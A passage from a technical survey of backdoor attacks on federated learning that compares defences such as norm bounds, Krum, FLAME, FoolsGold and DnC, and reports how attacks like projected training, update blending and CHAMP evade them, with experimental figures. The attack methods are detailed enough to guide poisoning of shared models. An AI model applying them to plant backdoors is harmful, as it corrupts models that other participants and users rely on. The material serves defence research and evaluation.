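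*KeTS* (2025) lowers a client's trust over successive rounds and stops sampling clients whose trust falls too far. Its second version also uses the shared model's recent change as a reference, and discards updates whose cosine similarity with it is below a threshold. The paper calls this "a complete solution against both targeted and untargeted attacks", based on tests against sign-flipping and label-flipping attacks. An attacker who knew the rule would find it easier to evade than FLTrust, because clients receive the shared model, and a malicious client that takes part in successive rounds can compute the reference by subtracting one model from the next.

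## Attacks on norm bounds

A norm bound requires neither a root dataset nor an honest majority, but it lets the attacker push the model in any direction in small steps. Researchers disagreed in 2019 and 2020 about whether small steps are enough to plant a backdoor. This turned out to depend mostly on which inputs the attacker targets and how often the attacker takes part in training.

### Clipping, rejecting and choosing the bound

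A server can clip an update that exceeds the norm bound, which means scaling it down to the permitted length, or it can reject the update. Sun and colleagues treat the two as equivalent, because an attacker who knows the bound keeps its updates within it, and the server accepts them under either rule. But rejection also discards long updates from honest clients, while clipping keeps their direction. Clipping also helps an attacker who doesn't know the bound, because the server scales an overlong update to the maximum permitted length. If the server rejected that update instead, the attacker would contribute nothing that round.

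*RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) combines norm bounds with secure aggregation, where the server never sees individual updates. Honest clients clip their own updates, and every client attaches a zero-knowledge proof that its hidden update respects the bound. The proof reveals nothing else about the update. If it fails, the server discards the update and flags the client. Sun and colleagues had left enforcing norm bounds under secure aggregation as an open problem in 2019.

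The server also has to choose between a fixed bound and one that adapts as honest updates get shorter. Lycklama and colleagues set the bound each round at 1.5 times the median length of the clients' updates. They avoid the mean because one client can raise it at will by sending a huge update. The resulting bounds ranged from 0.24 to 0.86 on handwritten digits and from 1.96 to 2.81 on CIFAR10.

Attackers can shift a median too, but only by a limited amount. If 8 of 20 clients are malicious and all send very long updates, the median falls between the tenth and eleventh shortest of the 12 honest updates. The bound is then near the top of the honest range instead of the middle, and the server clips the malicious updates to that higher value.

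Other adaptive rules are easier to manipulate. The backdoor-attack paper *FTA* (2023) tests a bound equal to the average length of the updates that remain after the server drops the largest and smallest. If the server drops only one at each end, two malicious clients could raise the bound without limit. *Practical Framework for Privacy-Preserving and Byzantine-robust Federated Learning* (2025) uses the median length as its main bound, but also calculates a smaller bound from the shortest update. A single client can push this smaller bound close to zero by sending an update of near-zero length.

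### Training inside the bound

The simplest way to meet a norm bound is to train a backdoor without the bound and then scale down the update, but this can stop the backdoor from working. Suppose a model has two parameters, and the backdoor works if the first rises by at least 0.4. Training without the bound produces the update (0.5, 1.2), which has length 1.3. Scaling it down to meet a bound of 0.5 gives (0.19, 0.46), which raises the first parameter too little. The update (0.45, 0.2) would work and has length 0.49, so it also meets the bound.

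Projected training looks for such updates. The attacker trains as usual, but whenever the local model $w$ has moved further than $\delta$ from the shared model $w_t$, the attacker pulls it back to the edge of the permitted ball:

$$w \leftarrow w_t + \delta\,\frac{w - w_t}{\|w - w_t\|}$$

Training then continues from there. Each further step can replace weight changes that contribute little to the backdoor with changes that contribute more. The finished update is already within the bound, so clipping leaves it unchanged.

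An attacker who sets the radius $\delta$ equal to the bound $M$ gets a local model in which the backdoor works, but averaging then dilutes the update. Sun and colleagues' attacker instead trains within a radius of $M/\beta$ and multiplies the update by the boost factor $\beta$ before sending it. With 30 clients per round and a bound of 3, the radius is only 0.1. This is how far the attacker can move the shared model in one round, so provided the honest updates are small, the attacker is training the model that averaging will produce.

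*Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for an attacker who doesn't know the bound. The attacker's training loss includes a penalty for distance from the shared model, which discourages long updates but doesn't cap their length.

### How small pushes add up

With 20 equally weighted clients, one of them malicious, and a norm bound $C$, the attacker can move the model by at most $C/20$ per round. Over 200 rounds, the attacker can move it by up to $10C$ by always pushing in the same direction, but only about $0.7C$ by pushing in a new random direction each round.

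The honest clients may push back. A rough model is that honest training removes a fixed fraction of the accumulated displacement each round:

| Fraction removed per round | Displacement after 200 rounds | Rounds until half is gone, once the attacker stops |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10C | never |
| 0.1% | 9.1C | 693 |
| 1% | 4.3C | 69 |
| 10% | 0.5C | 7 |
| 50% | 0.1C | 1 |

The first rows apply only to backdoors for inputs that no honest client holds. They do not apply to a backdoor that makes the model label ordinary 7s as 1s, because every client who has written a 7 will correct that error.

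The calculation also shows why tightening the bound stops helping once $C$ reaches the usual length of an honest update. The attacker can count for two clients when $C$ is twice that length, but only one when $C$ equals it. Below that, the server shortens honest updates too, so training and the attack slow down together and the attacker keeps a twentieth of the influence.

If the server samples clients at random, attackers push the model by an average of the malicious share times $C$ per round, regardless of how many clients it samples. The bound protects much less if the server weights clients by the dataset sizes they report. If one of 20 clients claims 19 times as much data as each of the others, it gets half the total weight.

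### The dispute of 2019 and 2020

Sun and colleagues tested a projected-training attack on digits from 3,383 writers. The server sampled 30 clients per round, and one malicious client took part in every round. The attacker wanted the model to label 7s from 30 chosen writers, about 300 images, as 1s. The attack didn't have to change how the model labelled other writers' 7s, and honest clients could hold correctly labelled copies of the targeted images.

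A bound of 3 stopped this attack. At 5, where clipping alone failed, Sun and colleagues added a little random noise to each parameter, which weakened the backdoor with little harm to ordinary accuracy. They give the noise level as 0.025 but call it a variance in one place and a standard deviation in another. If it is a variance, the noise is about six times larger. They concluded that clipping considerably limits known backdoor attacks, but warned that an attacker who plans over several rounds might do better.

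Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Attack of the Tails*, replied with the subtitle "Yes, You Really Can Backdoor Federated Learning". Their attacker targets "edge cases", inputs that are easy to recognise but have a very low probability under the clients' data. The rare input is its own trigger. They tested three such backdoors against defences, with one malicious client taking part every tenth round:

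| Data | Clients in total / per round | Backdoor | Norm bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR10 | 200 / 10 | Southwest Airlines planes labelled "truck" | 2 |
| Handwritten digits | 3,383 / 30 | 7s from old Swedish church records labelled "1" | 2 |
| Tweets | 1,948 / 10 | Praise for the film director Yorgos Lanthimos labelled "negative" | 1.5 |

With a carefully chosen radius, the projected attack got past all five defences tested: the norm bound, Krum, Multi-Krum, a geometric median and added noise. On CIFAR10, the radius was 2 against the norm bound, or 0.1 when the attacker scaled up the result after projection. Against the other aggregation rules, the attacker's update had to resemble the honest updates, so the attacker used a smaller radius that shrank during training.

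Attackers who only poisoned their training data, without trying to control the length of their updates, also got past the norm bound. They planted part of the backdoor in each round they joined. On CIFAR10, however, Krum and Multi-Krum stopped them.

In their digit experiment, Wang and colleagues used a tighter bound than the one that had worked in Sun and colleagues' digit experiment, and their attacker appeared a tenth as often, yet the backdoor still succeeded. The set-ups differ in some details, but the choice of target is the obvious explanation. Wang and colleagues tested this explanation by giving honest clients some of the rare images with correct labels. The attack weakened as the honest clients' share of these images grew, though it was still fairly strong when they held half.

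A theorem in the same paper bounds how far the parameters must move. It starts from adversarial examples, which are inputs with a small alteration, of size at most $\varepsilon$, that makes the model give a wrong answer. If these exist for a set of $k$ backdoor inputs, then changing one layer $W$ of a fully connected network is enough to produce the wrong answers without any alteration of the inputs, and the change needed is at most

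$$\|W - W'\| \le \frac{\varepsilon\sqrt{k}}{\rho}$$

Here $\rho$ is the smallest singular value of the matrix of the layer's responses to all ordinary and backdoor examples. The proof uses a change that keeps the responses to ordinary examples the same and gives each backdoor example the response its altered version would have produced. A model that is easy to fool would therefore be easy to backdoor with a short update.

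The theorem requires the layer to have at least as many units as there are examples. The CIFAR10 network in the paper has no fully connected layer with more than 512 units, and the dataset has 50,000 training images. The theorem explains why short backdoors are plausible in very large models, but it doesn't show that any particular bound must fail.

Wang and colleagues also point out that defending against rare inputs makes it harder for the model to learn from honest clients with rare data. When honest clients held correctly labelled Southwest planes, Krum never selected their updates. Adding noise reduced accuracy on those planes more than on the test set overall.

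### What norm bounds stop

Lycklama and colleagues tried to reconcile the two papers. They compared common targets (ordinary 7s, and green cars in CIFAR10) with the rare 7s and Southwest planes, under the bound of 1.5 times the median. The server sampled 30 of 3,383 clients per round for the digits and 40 of 100 for CIFAR10. The attacker controlled one client and used the attack from *Thinking Two Moves Ahead*, which simulates what the other clients will do next.

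| Attacker takes part in | Target | Digits | CIFAR10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One round | Common | fails | fails |
| One round | Rare | fails | fails |
| Every round | Common | below 10% success | below 10% success |
| Every round | Rare | 50% success after 75 rounds | 50% success after 500 rounds |

Without a bound, a single scaled-up update planted the backdoor in one round. Honest training then removed the backdoor within a few rounds when it had a common target, but the backdoor on rare digits lasted at least 200 rounds. In the rough model above, honest training would be removing perhaps a third of the displacement per round for the common target and well under 1% for the rare digits.

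A norm bound worked against attacks on common targets only within a certain range. Fixed bounds of 1 for digits and 5 for CIFAR10 stopped the attack with hardly any loss of accuracy. Bounds of 10 for digits and 30 for CIFAR10 were too loose, while bounds of 0.1 and 1, respectively, slowed honest training unnecessarily. Two other adaptive attacks, one of them plain projected training, did no better against a well-chosen bound.

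The protection also weakens as the attacker controls more clients. On digits, the backdoor for common targets had almost no success when up to 6.6% of each round's clients were malicious, but its success rate exceeded 50% when 26.7% were. On CIFAR10, it exceeded 50% only when half the clients were malicious. At these shares, crafted updates had only a modest advantage over simple data poisoning. The bound had limited each attacker to roughly the influence of an ordinary client with bad data, but there were enough attackers for the backdoor to succeed anyway.

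Untargeted attacks were easier to stop than backdoors. With reasonably tight bounds, they reduced accuracy by less than 6 percentage points after 500 rounds. They became effective only when the bound was about 30 times the median length, while backdoors had significant success at 15 times. Lycklama and colleagues averaged accuracy over the last 20 rounds, which is a better measure than accuracy in the best round of the run.

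An attacker can make any input rare by adding an artificial pattern to it. When Lycklama and colleagues stamped such a pattern on the common images, the attack's success rate rose by more than 85 points for digits and 25 for CIFAR10. Honest clients never see the pattern, so they don't correct what the model learns about it. A norm bound therefore handles most backdoors with artificial triggers badly, as it does other rare targets.

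Lycklama and colleagues still recommend norm bounds, because few attackers can take part round after round in a large system. A rough calculation from the digit experiment supports this argument for phone keyboards but not for a consortium of hospitals. In that experiment, one malicious client in 30 could shift the model by a total of at most 2.5 times the bound over 75 rounds. If the backdoor needs a shift of that size and none of it fades between rounds, an attacker with 1% of a large population would need about 250 rounds, and one with 0.01% about 25,000. One malicious member among 20 institutions, taking part in every round, would need only 50.

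### Clipping and noise on other data

Norm bounds mostly work less well on text than on digits. *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) reports that three backdoors in a model trained on Reddit comments still succeeded about 60% to 70% of the time under a bound of 10. Adding noise lowered two of these rates by only another 5 points. On tweets, the success rate was 43% under a bound of 15 and 35% with added noise.

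Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that clipping with noise failed once the attacker controlled 5% of the participants in a round, or 50 out of 1,000. Tighter bounds and stronger noise stopped the backdoor but greatly reduced the model's ordinary accuracy.

Some attacks need such small updates that a usable norm bound barely affects them. In *Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling* (2022), the attacker changes only the embeddings of a few rare words. The strictest bound that preserved ordinary performance disrupted the backdoor temporarily but left its final success rate nearly unchanged. The backdoor still worked about 75% of the time with twice as much noise as could be added without harming ordinary performance.

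The attack in *FTA* adapts the trigger so that the model has to change less to learn it. On three image datasets, clipping affected it less than older attacks. On a fourth, of handwritten characters, the bound failed against the older attacks too. Honest updates there had a norm of about 1.2 in round 10, compared with 0.3 on Fashion-MNIST, so a bound based on their average barely restricted malicious updates.

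### One malicious client among twenty

Fenaux and colleagues tested the small-group case, with 20 clients and an attacker who sees the honest updates and knows every threshold. Against a norm bound the attacker hardly needs that knowledge. Each malicious client trains a backdoored update $u$ and sends

$$u' = M\,\frac{u}{\|u\|}$$

so that it always uses its full allowance. The attack on Krum is more elaborate. As in the attack of Fang and colleagues, the malicious clients support one update with copies. With 8 malicious clients out of 20, the copies fill 7 of the 10 neighbour places that Krum counts. If Krum would still reject the update, the attacker mixes it with the honest average:

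$$u' = \alpha\,u_{\text{mal}} + (1-\alpha)\,u_{\text{honest}}$$

The attacker simulates Krum and uses up to ten steps of binary search to find the largest $\alpha$ that Krum accepts. A single malicious client has no copies of its update near it, but Krum favours central updates, so it can still select the malicious one if the client mixes in enough of the honest average. The selected update then becomes the entire aggregate, whereas under a norm bound the same client's update would have one-twentieth of the weight.

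These are the results on CIFAR10, averaged over three runs, where "broke" means a success rate above 50%:

| Defence | Fewest malicious clients that broke it | Success rate / accuracy at that number | Success rate / accuracy with 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain averaging | 1 | 99.6% / 83.0% | 99.99% / 84.6% |
| Norm bound | 1 | 90.5% / 87.9% | 99.97% / 86.3% |
| Krum | 1 | 97.3% / 78.9% | 99.98% / 79.9% |
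| Median of means (median of random groups' averages) | 2 | 99.8% / 83.5% | 99.99% / 84.3% |
| FLAME | 2 | 55.6% / 82.2% | 98.3% / 80.1% |
| Multi-Metrics (keeps the 30% of updates that look most typical) | 4 | 98.9% / 76.2% | 99.3% / 78.6% |

The norm bound's margin against this backdoor was 9 points with one malicious client and zero with eight. Fenaux and colleagues found that one malicious client was enough for the attack to succeed unless the bound was so tight that it would greatly reduce accuracy.

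This result probably doesn't contradict Lycklama and colleagues, who stopped a persistent attacker with a well-chosen bound. They stopped backdoors for common inputs, while the backdoors here most likely use stamped triggers, which behave like rare inputs. The malicious share was also higher here, at 5% instead of 2.5% to 3.3%.

### Fine-tuning away what the bound lets through

Fenaux and colleagues respond by having the server repair the model afterwards. The server holds a small clean dataset, as in FLTrust, but uses it to continue training the aggregated model. They adapted an existing method whose learning rate starts high, to dislodge the backdoor, and then falls. In federated models the high rate often destroyed the parameters, so they limited the length of each training step and called the result clipped super-fine-tuning. The server used 2,000 images (4% of the training data), fewer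 than the average client's 2,400. More data helped very little.

Fine-tuning alone failed against a single malicious client, whose attack had a success rate of 87.5%. The attacker scaled up the update until fine-tuning could not remove the backdoor without ruining the model. A norm bound or a filter prevents this scaling. Fenaux and colleagues therefore argue for combining one of these with fine-tuning, because the bound or filter limits the attacker to small changes, which fine-tuning removes. The attacker can then succeed only with an update small enough to pass the bound or filter but large enough to survive fine-tuning.

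| First defence | Fewest malicious clients that broke it alone | With fine-tuning added | Success rate / accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FLAME | 2 | not broken by 8 | 13.7% / 74.9% |
| Krum | 1 | not broken by 8 | 26.9% / 76.0% |
| Multi-Metrics | 4 | not broken by 8 | 35.5% / 79.6% |
| Norm bound | 1 | 4 | 67.9% / 83.5% |
| Median of means | 2 | 2 | 84.7% / 79.1% |

Fine-tuning helped the norm bound withstand one or two malicious clients, but four still broke it. Several clients sending updates at the limit of the bound can together move the model too far for fine-tuning to bring it back. Krum improved the most, going from failing against one malicious client to withstanding eight.

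The three successful combinations also worked on non-IID CIFAR10 and on MNIST digits, where attack success rates were between 12% and 38%. Older, non-adaptive attacks reached about 3% to 4% against them, except for model replacement against the combination with Krum, which reached 22%.

With eight malicious clients, FLAME with fine-tuning cut the backdoor success rate by 86 points compared with plain averaging, Krum by 73 and Multi-Metrics by 64. These are large reductions against an attacker who knew more than any real one is likely to know. Accuracy was 5 to 10 points lower than with plain averaging under attack. Krum itself caused most of its accuracy loss, since fine-tuning lowered its accuracy only from 79.9% to 76.0%. The 50% threshold also matters, since more than a third of triggered images still produced the attacker's output with Multi-Metrics.

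The bigger doubt is whether the attacker adapted to the combination. Fenaux and colleagues reused the attacks designed for each first defence. They argue that these attacks are also the best ones against the pair, because both defences depend only on how far the malicious updates deviate from the honest ones. But they treat the deviation as a single number. Two updates of the same length can point in different directions, and fine-tuning may undo one much more easily than the other. An attacker could simulate the server's fine-tuning on similar clean data and use projected training to look for a backdoor that survives it, much as *Thinking Two Moves Ahead* simulates future honest updates. Until someone runs that attack, the results for the combined defences are an upper limit on their margin.

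## Attacks on clustering and outlier filters

A norm bound limits the size of each malicious update, but the server still averages that update into the model. A filter is meant to exclude it. The three filters explained here rely on different assumptions, some of which conflict. FLAME is based on the assumption that honest clients resemble one another, FoolsGold on the assumption that malicious clients do, and the spectral filter DnC on the assumption that the attack causes more variation than the differences among honest clients. An attacker who knows which assumption the server relies on can try to violate it.

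### FLAME

In each round, FLAME takes these steps:

1. The server computes the cosine distance (one minus the cosine similarity) between every pair of clients.
2. HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm, groups clients that lie close together. It works out from the data how close is close enough. The server sets only the smallest permitted group, $n/2 + 1$ of the $n$ clients, so there can be at most one group. The server drops everyone outside it.
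3. The server takes the median length $S$ of all $n$ updates, including the rejected ones, and shrinks any accepted update that is longer.
4. The server averages the accepted updates and adds random noise to every parameter, with standard deviation $\lambda S$.

The minimum group size protects against an attack that works on filters that always split clients into two groups. The attacker has some clients plant a backdoor and others send random models. The random models form one group, so the backdoored models fall into the other group with the honest ones. FLAME can treat both kinds of malicious client as outliers if more than half of all clients are honest and send models that point in similar directions.

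Nguyen and colleagues derive the noise level from differential privacy, a framework for hiding the influence of single data points:

$$\lambda = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{2\ln\frac{1.25}{\delta}}$$

Smaller values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ give a stronger guarantee. The paper calls a model "backdoor-free" if it has enough of this noise, but a model stays usable only with a little. With 100,000 parameters, the norm of the noise exceeds $S$ unless $\lambda$ is below about 0.003. At that $\lambda$, with $\delta = 10^{-5}$, $\varepsilon$ is about 1,500, but a meaningful guarantee usually needs a single-digit $\varepsilon$. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that a proof for deep networks is an open problem, so only experiments can show whether the noise removes a backdoor.

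The first step is also ambiguous. The text describes angles between updates, but the pseudocode compares whole local models, and as with Faker, the two comparisons can give very different results.

### FoolsGold

Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh designed FoolsGold against an attacker who runs many fake clients with one shared goal. The server adds up each client's updates over all rounds so far, which gives a history $H_k$, and lowers the weight of any client whose history resembles another's. In simplified form, the weight is

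$$\alpha_k = 1 - \max_{j \ne k} \cos(H_k, H_j)$$

FoolsGold also protects honest clients that happen to resemble a malicious one, and pushes each client's weight towards 0 or 1. It focuses on the network's last layer, where the effect of wrong labels is clearest.

This rule doesn't require an honest majority. It could in principle defeat 90 malicious clients out of 100 if they all sent similar updates. But it only works if there are at least two malicious clients and the honest clients differ from one another, so non-IID data can help it.

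FoolsGold penalises clients that send similar updates, so it does little to stop a lone attacker. In *Stealth by Conformity*, McGaughey, Martínez del Rincón and Alouani (2025) placed one malicious client among ten and had it train on ordinary poisoned data. The backdoor's success rate on CIFAR10 was 47.0% with FoolsGold and 50.6% with plain averaging. On Fashion-MNIST, the rates were 98.8% and 99.2%.

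### DnC

Divide-and-conquer, or DnC, is the spectral filter that Shejwalkar and Houmansadr proposed alongside their Min-Max attack. The server picks a random subset of the parameters to save computation and subtracts the average update. It then finds the direction $v$ along which the updates vary most and gives each client the score

$$\big(v^\top(\Delta_k - \bar\Delta)\big)^2$$

The server removes the clients with the highest scores, repeats this with other random subsets, and averages only the updates from clients it never removed. The number it removes depends on its estimate of how many clients are malicious, so DnC needs a reasonable upper limit on the number of malicious clients. It also needs the attack to dominate the direction $v$.

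A calculation shows how large a shift can stay hidden. Suppose a share $a$ of the clients shift their updates by a distance $s$ in one direction and otherwise vary as honest clients do. This adds $a(1-a)s^2$ to the variance in that direction. If honest updates hardly vary there, the attack stays out of the main direction as long as

$$a(1-a)\,s^2 < \sigma_{\max}^2$$

where $\sigma_{\max}^2$ is the honest variance along the direction in which honest clients differ most. With 20% malicious clients, $s$ can be as large as $2.5\,\sigma_{\max}$, which moves the average by half of $\sigma_{\max}$. DnC then removes honest clients at the two ends of the wrong direction. Non-IID data increases $\sigma_{\max}$ and so gives the attacker more room.

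### One set of clients, two filters

Suppose seven clients send two-parameter updates of length 1, so each update is determined by its angle. The four honest clients' updates are at 0°, 20°, 40° and 60°, and the three malicious clients can choose their angles. FLAME requires each group to have at least four members. For FoolsGold, the table uses the simplified weights and treats each update as the client's whole history.

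| Malicious angles | Malicious share of the weight under FoolsGold | FLAME |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 150°, 150°, 150° | 0% | drops all three |
| 110°, 150°, 190° | 74% | drops all three |
| 80°, 100°, 120° | 43% | has no gap at which to separate them |

When the malicious clients all send the same update, FoolsGold gives them no weight. Spreading their updates 40° apart defeats it. Each malicious client then has a cosine similarity of 0.77 to its nearest neighbour and a weight of 0.23, while the honest clients, whose updates are only 20° apart, have weights of 0.06. The model moves at about 128°, which is slightly backwards relative to the honest average at 30°.

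Spreading doesn't help against FLAME, because the gaps of 40° and 50° separate the malicious updates from the honest group, and three clients are too few to form their own group. To pass FLAME, the attackers have to move closer. In the last row, they extend the honest group in equal steps of 20°. Both filters then treat all seven clients alike, but the attack is much weaker and turns the average only from 30° to 60°.

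Honest updates in a real network are much less similar to one another than in this example, so FoolsGold would normally give them higher weights. The attackers' updates still only need to differ from one another as much as the honest clients' updates do.

### Blending into the honest group

*A Learning-Based Attack Framework to Break SOTA Poisoning Defenses in Federated Learning* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024) turns blending into a general method. The attacker mixes a backdoored update with an honest reference, as Fenaux and colleagues' attacker did against Krum, and uses the smallest share of the reference that satisfies the Min-Max condition. Against FLAME, the condition applies to cosine distances, and the attacker restores the update's length after blending. The method learns only the share of the reference, which a binary search finds in about five steps.

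They varied the attacker's knowledge in two ways. The attacker either knew the server's rule or used plain Euclidean distance against any rule, and either saw the honest updates or estimated them by training on the malicious clients' clean data. Each malicious client poisoned half its data, and training lasted 200 rounds. The baseline was an older attack, the distributed backdoor attack (DBA), which gives each malicious client only a part of the trigger. These are the attack success rates against FLAME:

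| Dataset | Malicious share | DBA | Knows the rule and the honest updates | Knows neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fashion-MNIST, IID | 2% | 2% | 61% | 43% |
| Fashion-MNIST, IID | 20% | 19% | 96% | 74% |
| CIFAR10, IID | 2% | 3% | 65% | 48% |
| CIFAR10, IID | 20% | 27% | 79% | 63% |
| Handwritten characters, non-IID | 2% | 20% | 64% | 51% |
| Handwritten characters, non-IID | 20% | 43% | 93% | 86% |

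Ordinary accuracy stayed within about three points of its level without an attack. FLAME would have looked very good on the two IID datasets if it had been tested only against DBA. Even an attacker who knew neither the rule nor the honest updates did far more damage than DBA. This roughly agrees with Fenaux and colleagues, who broke FLAME with two malicious clients out of 20.

Small malicious updates add up over many rounds here, as they do under a norm bound, which makes the small malicious share less surprising. One client among 50 that always sends an update of the median length can move the model by up to four times that length in 200 rounds.

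Yang and colleagues don't report the attack's success rate against plain averaging, so the table doesn't show exactly how much FLAME helped. Since that rate can't exceed 100%, FLAME lowered it on CIFAR10 by at most 35 points with 2% malicious clients and 21 points with 20%. They also describe FLAME without its noise step. If they left it out of the experiments too, the full defence may do somewhat better.

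The framework also evaded FLDetector, which uses each client's history instead of comparing clients within a round. FLDetector predicts a client's next update from its previous one and the recent change in the shared model, averages the prediction errors over several rounds, and separates the clients with large errors. The malicious clients' errors looked much like those of the honest clients. With 10% malicious clients, and an attacker who knew neither the rule nor the honest updates, the attack's success rate was 99% on Fashion-MNIST, 72% on CIFAR10 and 63% on handwritten characters.

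Malicious clients may not need optimisation to blend in with honest ones. Ye, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Breaking the Illusion* that malicious clients could get past FLAME by training less. When each client held only two classes of CIFAR10 images, FLAME stopped the backdoor if malicious clients made three, six or nine passes over their data, but not if they made one. FoolsGold stopped the attack when 40% or 50% of a malicious client's data was poisoned, but not when 20% was. Testing a filter against an aggressive attacker can therefore overstate how well it works.

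### Becoming the densest group

Attackers can also send nearly identical updates that form the core of the group the server accepts. FLAME's minimum group size prevents a malicious minority from forming that group alone, but the group can also include honest clients whose updates are close enough. With 20 clients, 9 of them malicious, the group needs 11 members. The 9 copies therefore need only two honest neighbours, while an entirely honest group would need all 11 honest clients. If the honest updates are scattered, the malicious group may well form first, and the server then drops the other nine honest clients. This may help explain why AutoAdapt's nine attackers got past a clustering filter so easily. With only 4 malicious clients, the copies would need seven honest neighbours.

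MDAM has a similar weakness. In this defence, each client sends its momentum, a running average of its gradients that smooths out random variation. The server then chooses the group of $n - f$ clients with the smallest maximum distance between any two members, and averages their momentum. Here $f$ is the largest number of malicious clients the server expects. If the attackers send $f$ identical updates, a group that includes them needs only $n - 2f$ honest members. With 50 clients, the group needs 40 of the 45 honest clients when 10% are malicious, but only 20 of the 35 when 30% are.

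Yang and colleagues' results show how steeply this helps the attacker. These are the success rates for an attacker who knows the rule and the honest updates, followed by those for one who knows neither:

| Malicious share | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR10 | Handwritten characters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 1% / 1% | 14% / 8% | 30% / 24% |
| 10% | 1% / 1% | 67% / 43% | 83% / 47% |
| 20% | 99% / 45% | 81% / 80% | 89% / 78% |
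| 30% | 100% / 67% | 92% / 88% | 96% / 85% |

On Fashion-MNIST, MDAM withstood attacks when 10% of clients were malicious, while FLAME failed at 2%. On handwritten characters, even the split-trigger attack succeeded 43% of the time when 10% of clients were malicious.

FoolsGold is a natural defence against identical updates because it penalises them. Running it alongside FLAME would force attackers to send updates that are close to those of the honest clients but not to one another, as in the last row of the seven-client example. This weakens the attack but doesn't stop it.

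### When honest clients don't form a group

Ye and colleagues tested nine filters on different kinds of non-IID data. They used 100 clients, 30 of them malicious, with 25 taking part in each round, and poisoned 20% of each malicious client's data. The main attack was DBA, which isn't designed to defeat any of the nine filters. They counted a defence as successful if it kept the backdoor's success rate below 20% and lowered accuracy by no more than three points.

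FLAME worked in most CIFAR10 settings but failed when classes were very unevenly distributed among the clients, where the backdoor succeeded 91.9% of the time. FoolsGold worked when clients had noisy images or different amounts of data, but when they had different mixtures of classes, the backdoor succeeded more than 92% of the time. Ye and colleagues explain that uneven classes make the malicious clients' last layers differ too, so FoolsGold no longer identifies them as similar. DBA's split trigger probably adds to this, since it already makes the malicious clients less similar.

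They then made the data gradually less even to find where each defence breaks. They set the class mixture with a Dirichlet distribution, in which a smaller $\alpha$ makes the classes more uneven. On CIFAR10, FLAME worked down to $\alpha = 0.4$. The defences gave even less protection on harder tasks. On CINIC-10, which has the same ten classes but 4.5 times as many images, nearly every defence failed in nearly every setting.

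Ye and colleagues found that a defence generally succeeded only if it detected more than 95% of malicious clients. With an average of 7.5 malicious clients per round, a defence that detects exactly 95% of them still lets through about three malicious updates every eight rounds.

In the most extreme test, each honest client held images of a single class, and the malicious clients shared a set of rare images with wrong labels. Only FoolsGold stopped this attack, because the malicious clients were the only ones that resembled one another. Ye and colleagues point out that the attackers could evade FoolsGold by adding random noise to their updates.

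They conclude that no filter of this kind can reliably stop backdoors on non-IID data, though they still recommend FLAME and two others where clients' data differ only mildly. The failures are strong evidence, since a defence that can't stop a fixed attack won't stop the best adaptive one either. Stopping a fixed attack is much weaker evidence that a defence works, especially as Yang and colleagues broke FLAME on IID data, which is easier to defend.

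### Shifting the centre over time

Some filters compare clients with a centre that depends on earlier rounds, which lets attackers move the standard by which the server judges them. Suppose the server accepts updates within a distance $r$ of the previous round's average, the honest average stays at zero, and a share $a$ of the accepted clients always sit at the edge of the permitted range. The centre then settles where

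$$c = a(c + r), \qquad \text{so} \qquad c = \frac{a}{1-a}\,r$$

With 20% malicious clients, the centre moves by a quarter of $r$, and the attackers can send updates $1.25r$ from the honest average. With 45%, they can reach $1.8r$. The effect is larger if the server drops honest clients on the far side, because this increases the attackers' share of the accepted updates.

FLAME recalculates its group from scratch each round, so attackers can't shift its centre in this way. But all clients start from the shared model, and Ye and colleagues argue that once one poisoned update gets into that model, later ones become harder to detect. In their single-class experiment, the shared model learned more from the consistent malicious clients than from the scattered honest ones. FLDetector then rated the malicious clients as more predictable than the honest ones.

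The server can counter this by keeping its standard fixed or by basing it on data that clients can't influence. However, honest updates change during training, so a fixed standard can become outdated.

### Using the shared model as feedback

The attacks described so far need an estimate of the honest updates. CHAMP, an attack by McGaughey and colleagues, needs only the shared model that every client receives. Each round, the malicious client checks whether its last update passed the filter and adjusts the next one.

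The client first trains six small models on its own data, three with a backdoor and three without. It uses their outputs on triggered images to train a classifier that recognises backdoored models. Applied to the shared model, this classifier gives a value $v_t$ between 0 and 1, which estimates how far the backdoor has entered. The client then trains with a penalty for distance from the previous shared model, much as Bagdasaryan and colleagues' attacker did, but resets the penalty's weight every round to one minus the average of the last few values of $v_t$. The penalty therefore grows when the backdoor isn't entering the shared model and shrinks once it is, so that the client poisons more strongly. The classifier detects a backdoor before the model's answers change, so it guides the attack better than the measured success rate would.

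McGaughey and colleagues tested nine aggregation rules with IID data and ten clients, one of them malicious, all taking part in every round. These are some of the success rates for ordinary poisoned data, followed by those for CHAMP:

| Aggregation rule | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Krum | 0.2% → 99.8% | 3.1% → 100% |
| Multi-Krum | 0.4% → 99.2% | 1.4% → 83.0% |
| Bulyan | 0% → 96.1% | 0.8% → 82.1% |
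| AlignIns (filters by direction) | 0.2% → 98.4% | 2.5% → 33.6% |
| Median | 24.3% → 20.4% | 18.4% → 29.4% |
| FoolsGold | 98.8% → 98.6% | 47.0% → 47.5% |

The rules that select whole clients did best against the simple attack and lost the most against CHAMP, probably because the distance penalty makes the malicious update short. If honest updates have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, they are 1.41 apart, but an update close to zero is only about 1 away from each of them. Krum therefore selects it, and it becomes the whole aggregate. The median doesn't select clients, so being short helps a malicious update much less.

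This explanation also fits the paper's finding that penalising Euclidean distance worked against Krum on CIFAR10, while penalising cosine distance from the shared model left the success rate at 2.5%. A cosine penalty does little to shorten an update. For each rule, the table gives the best result from three distance measures, chosen afterwards, which slightly favours the attacker. However, the CIFAR10 figures for Krum, Multi-Krum, Bulyan and AlignIns all came from one measure, the Huber loss.

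An operator might notice CHAMP on Fashion-MNIST, where accuracy under Krum was 81.7%, compared with 88.2% under ordinary poisoning. A server could also reject updates that are much too short, or rescale all updates to one length as FLTrust does. McGaughey and colleagues didn't test FLAME or DnC. If FLAME compares the directions of updates, shortening an update shouldn't help it pass.

### Filtering in blocks

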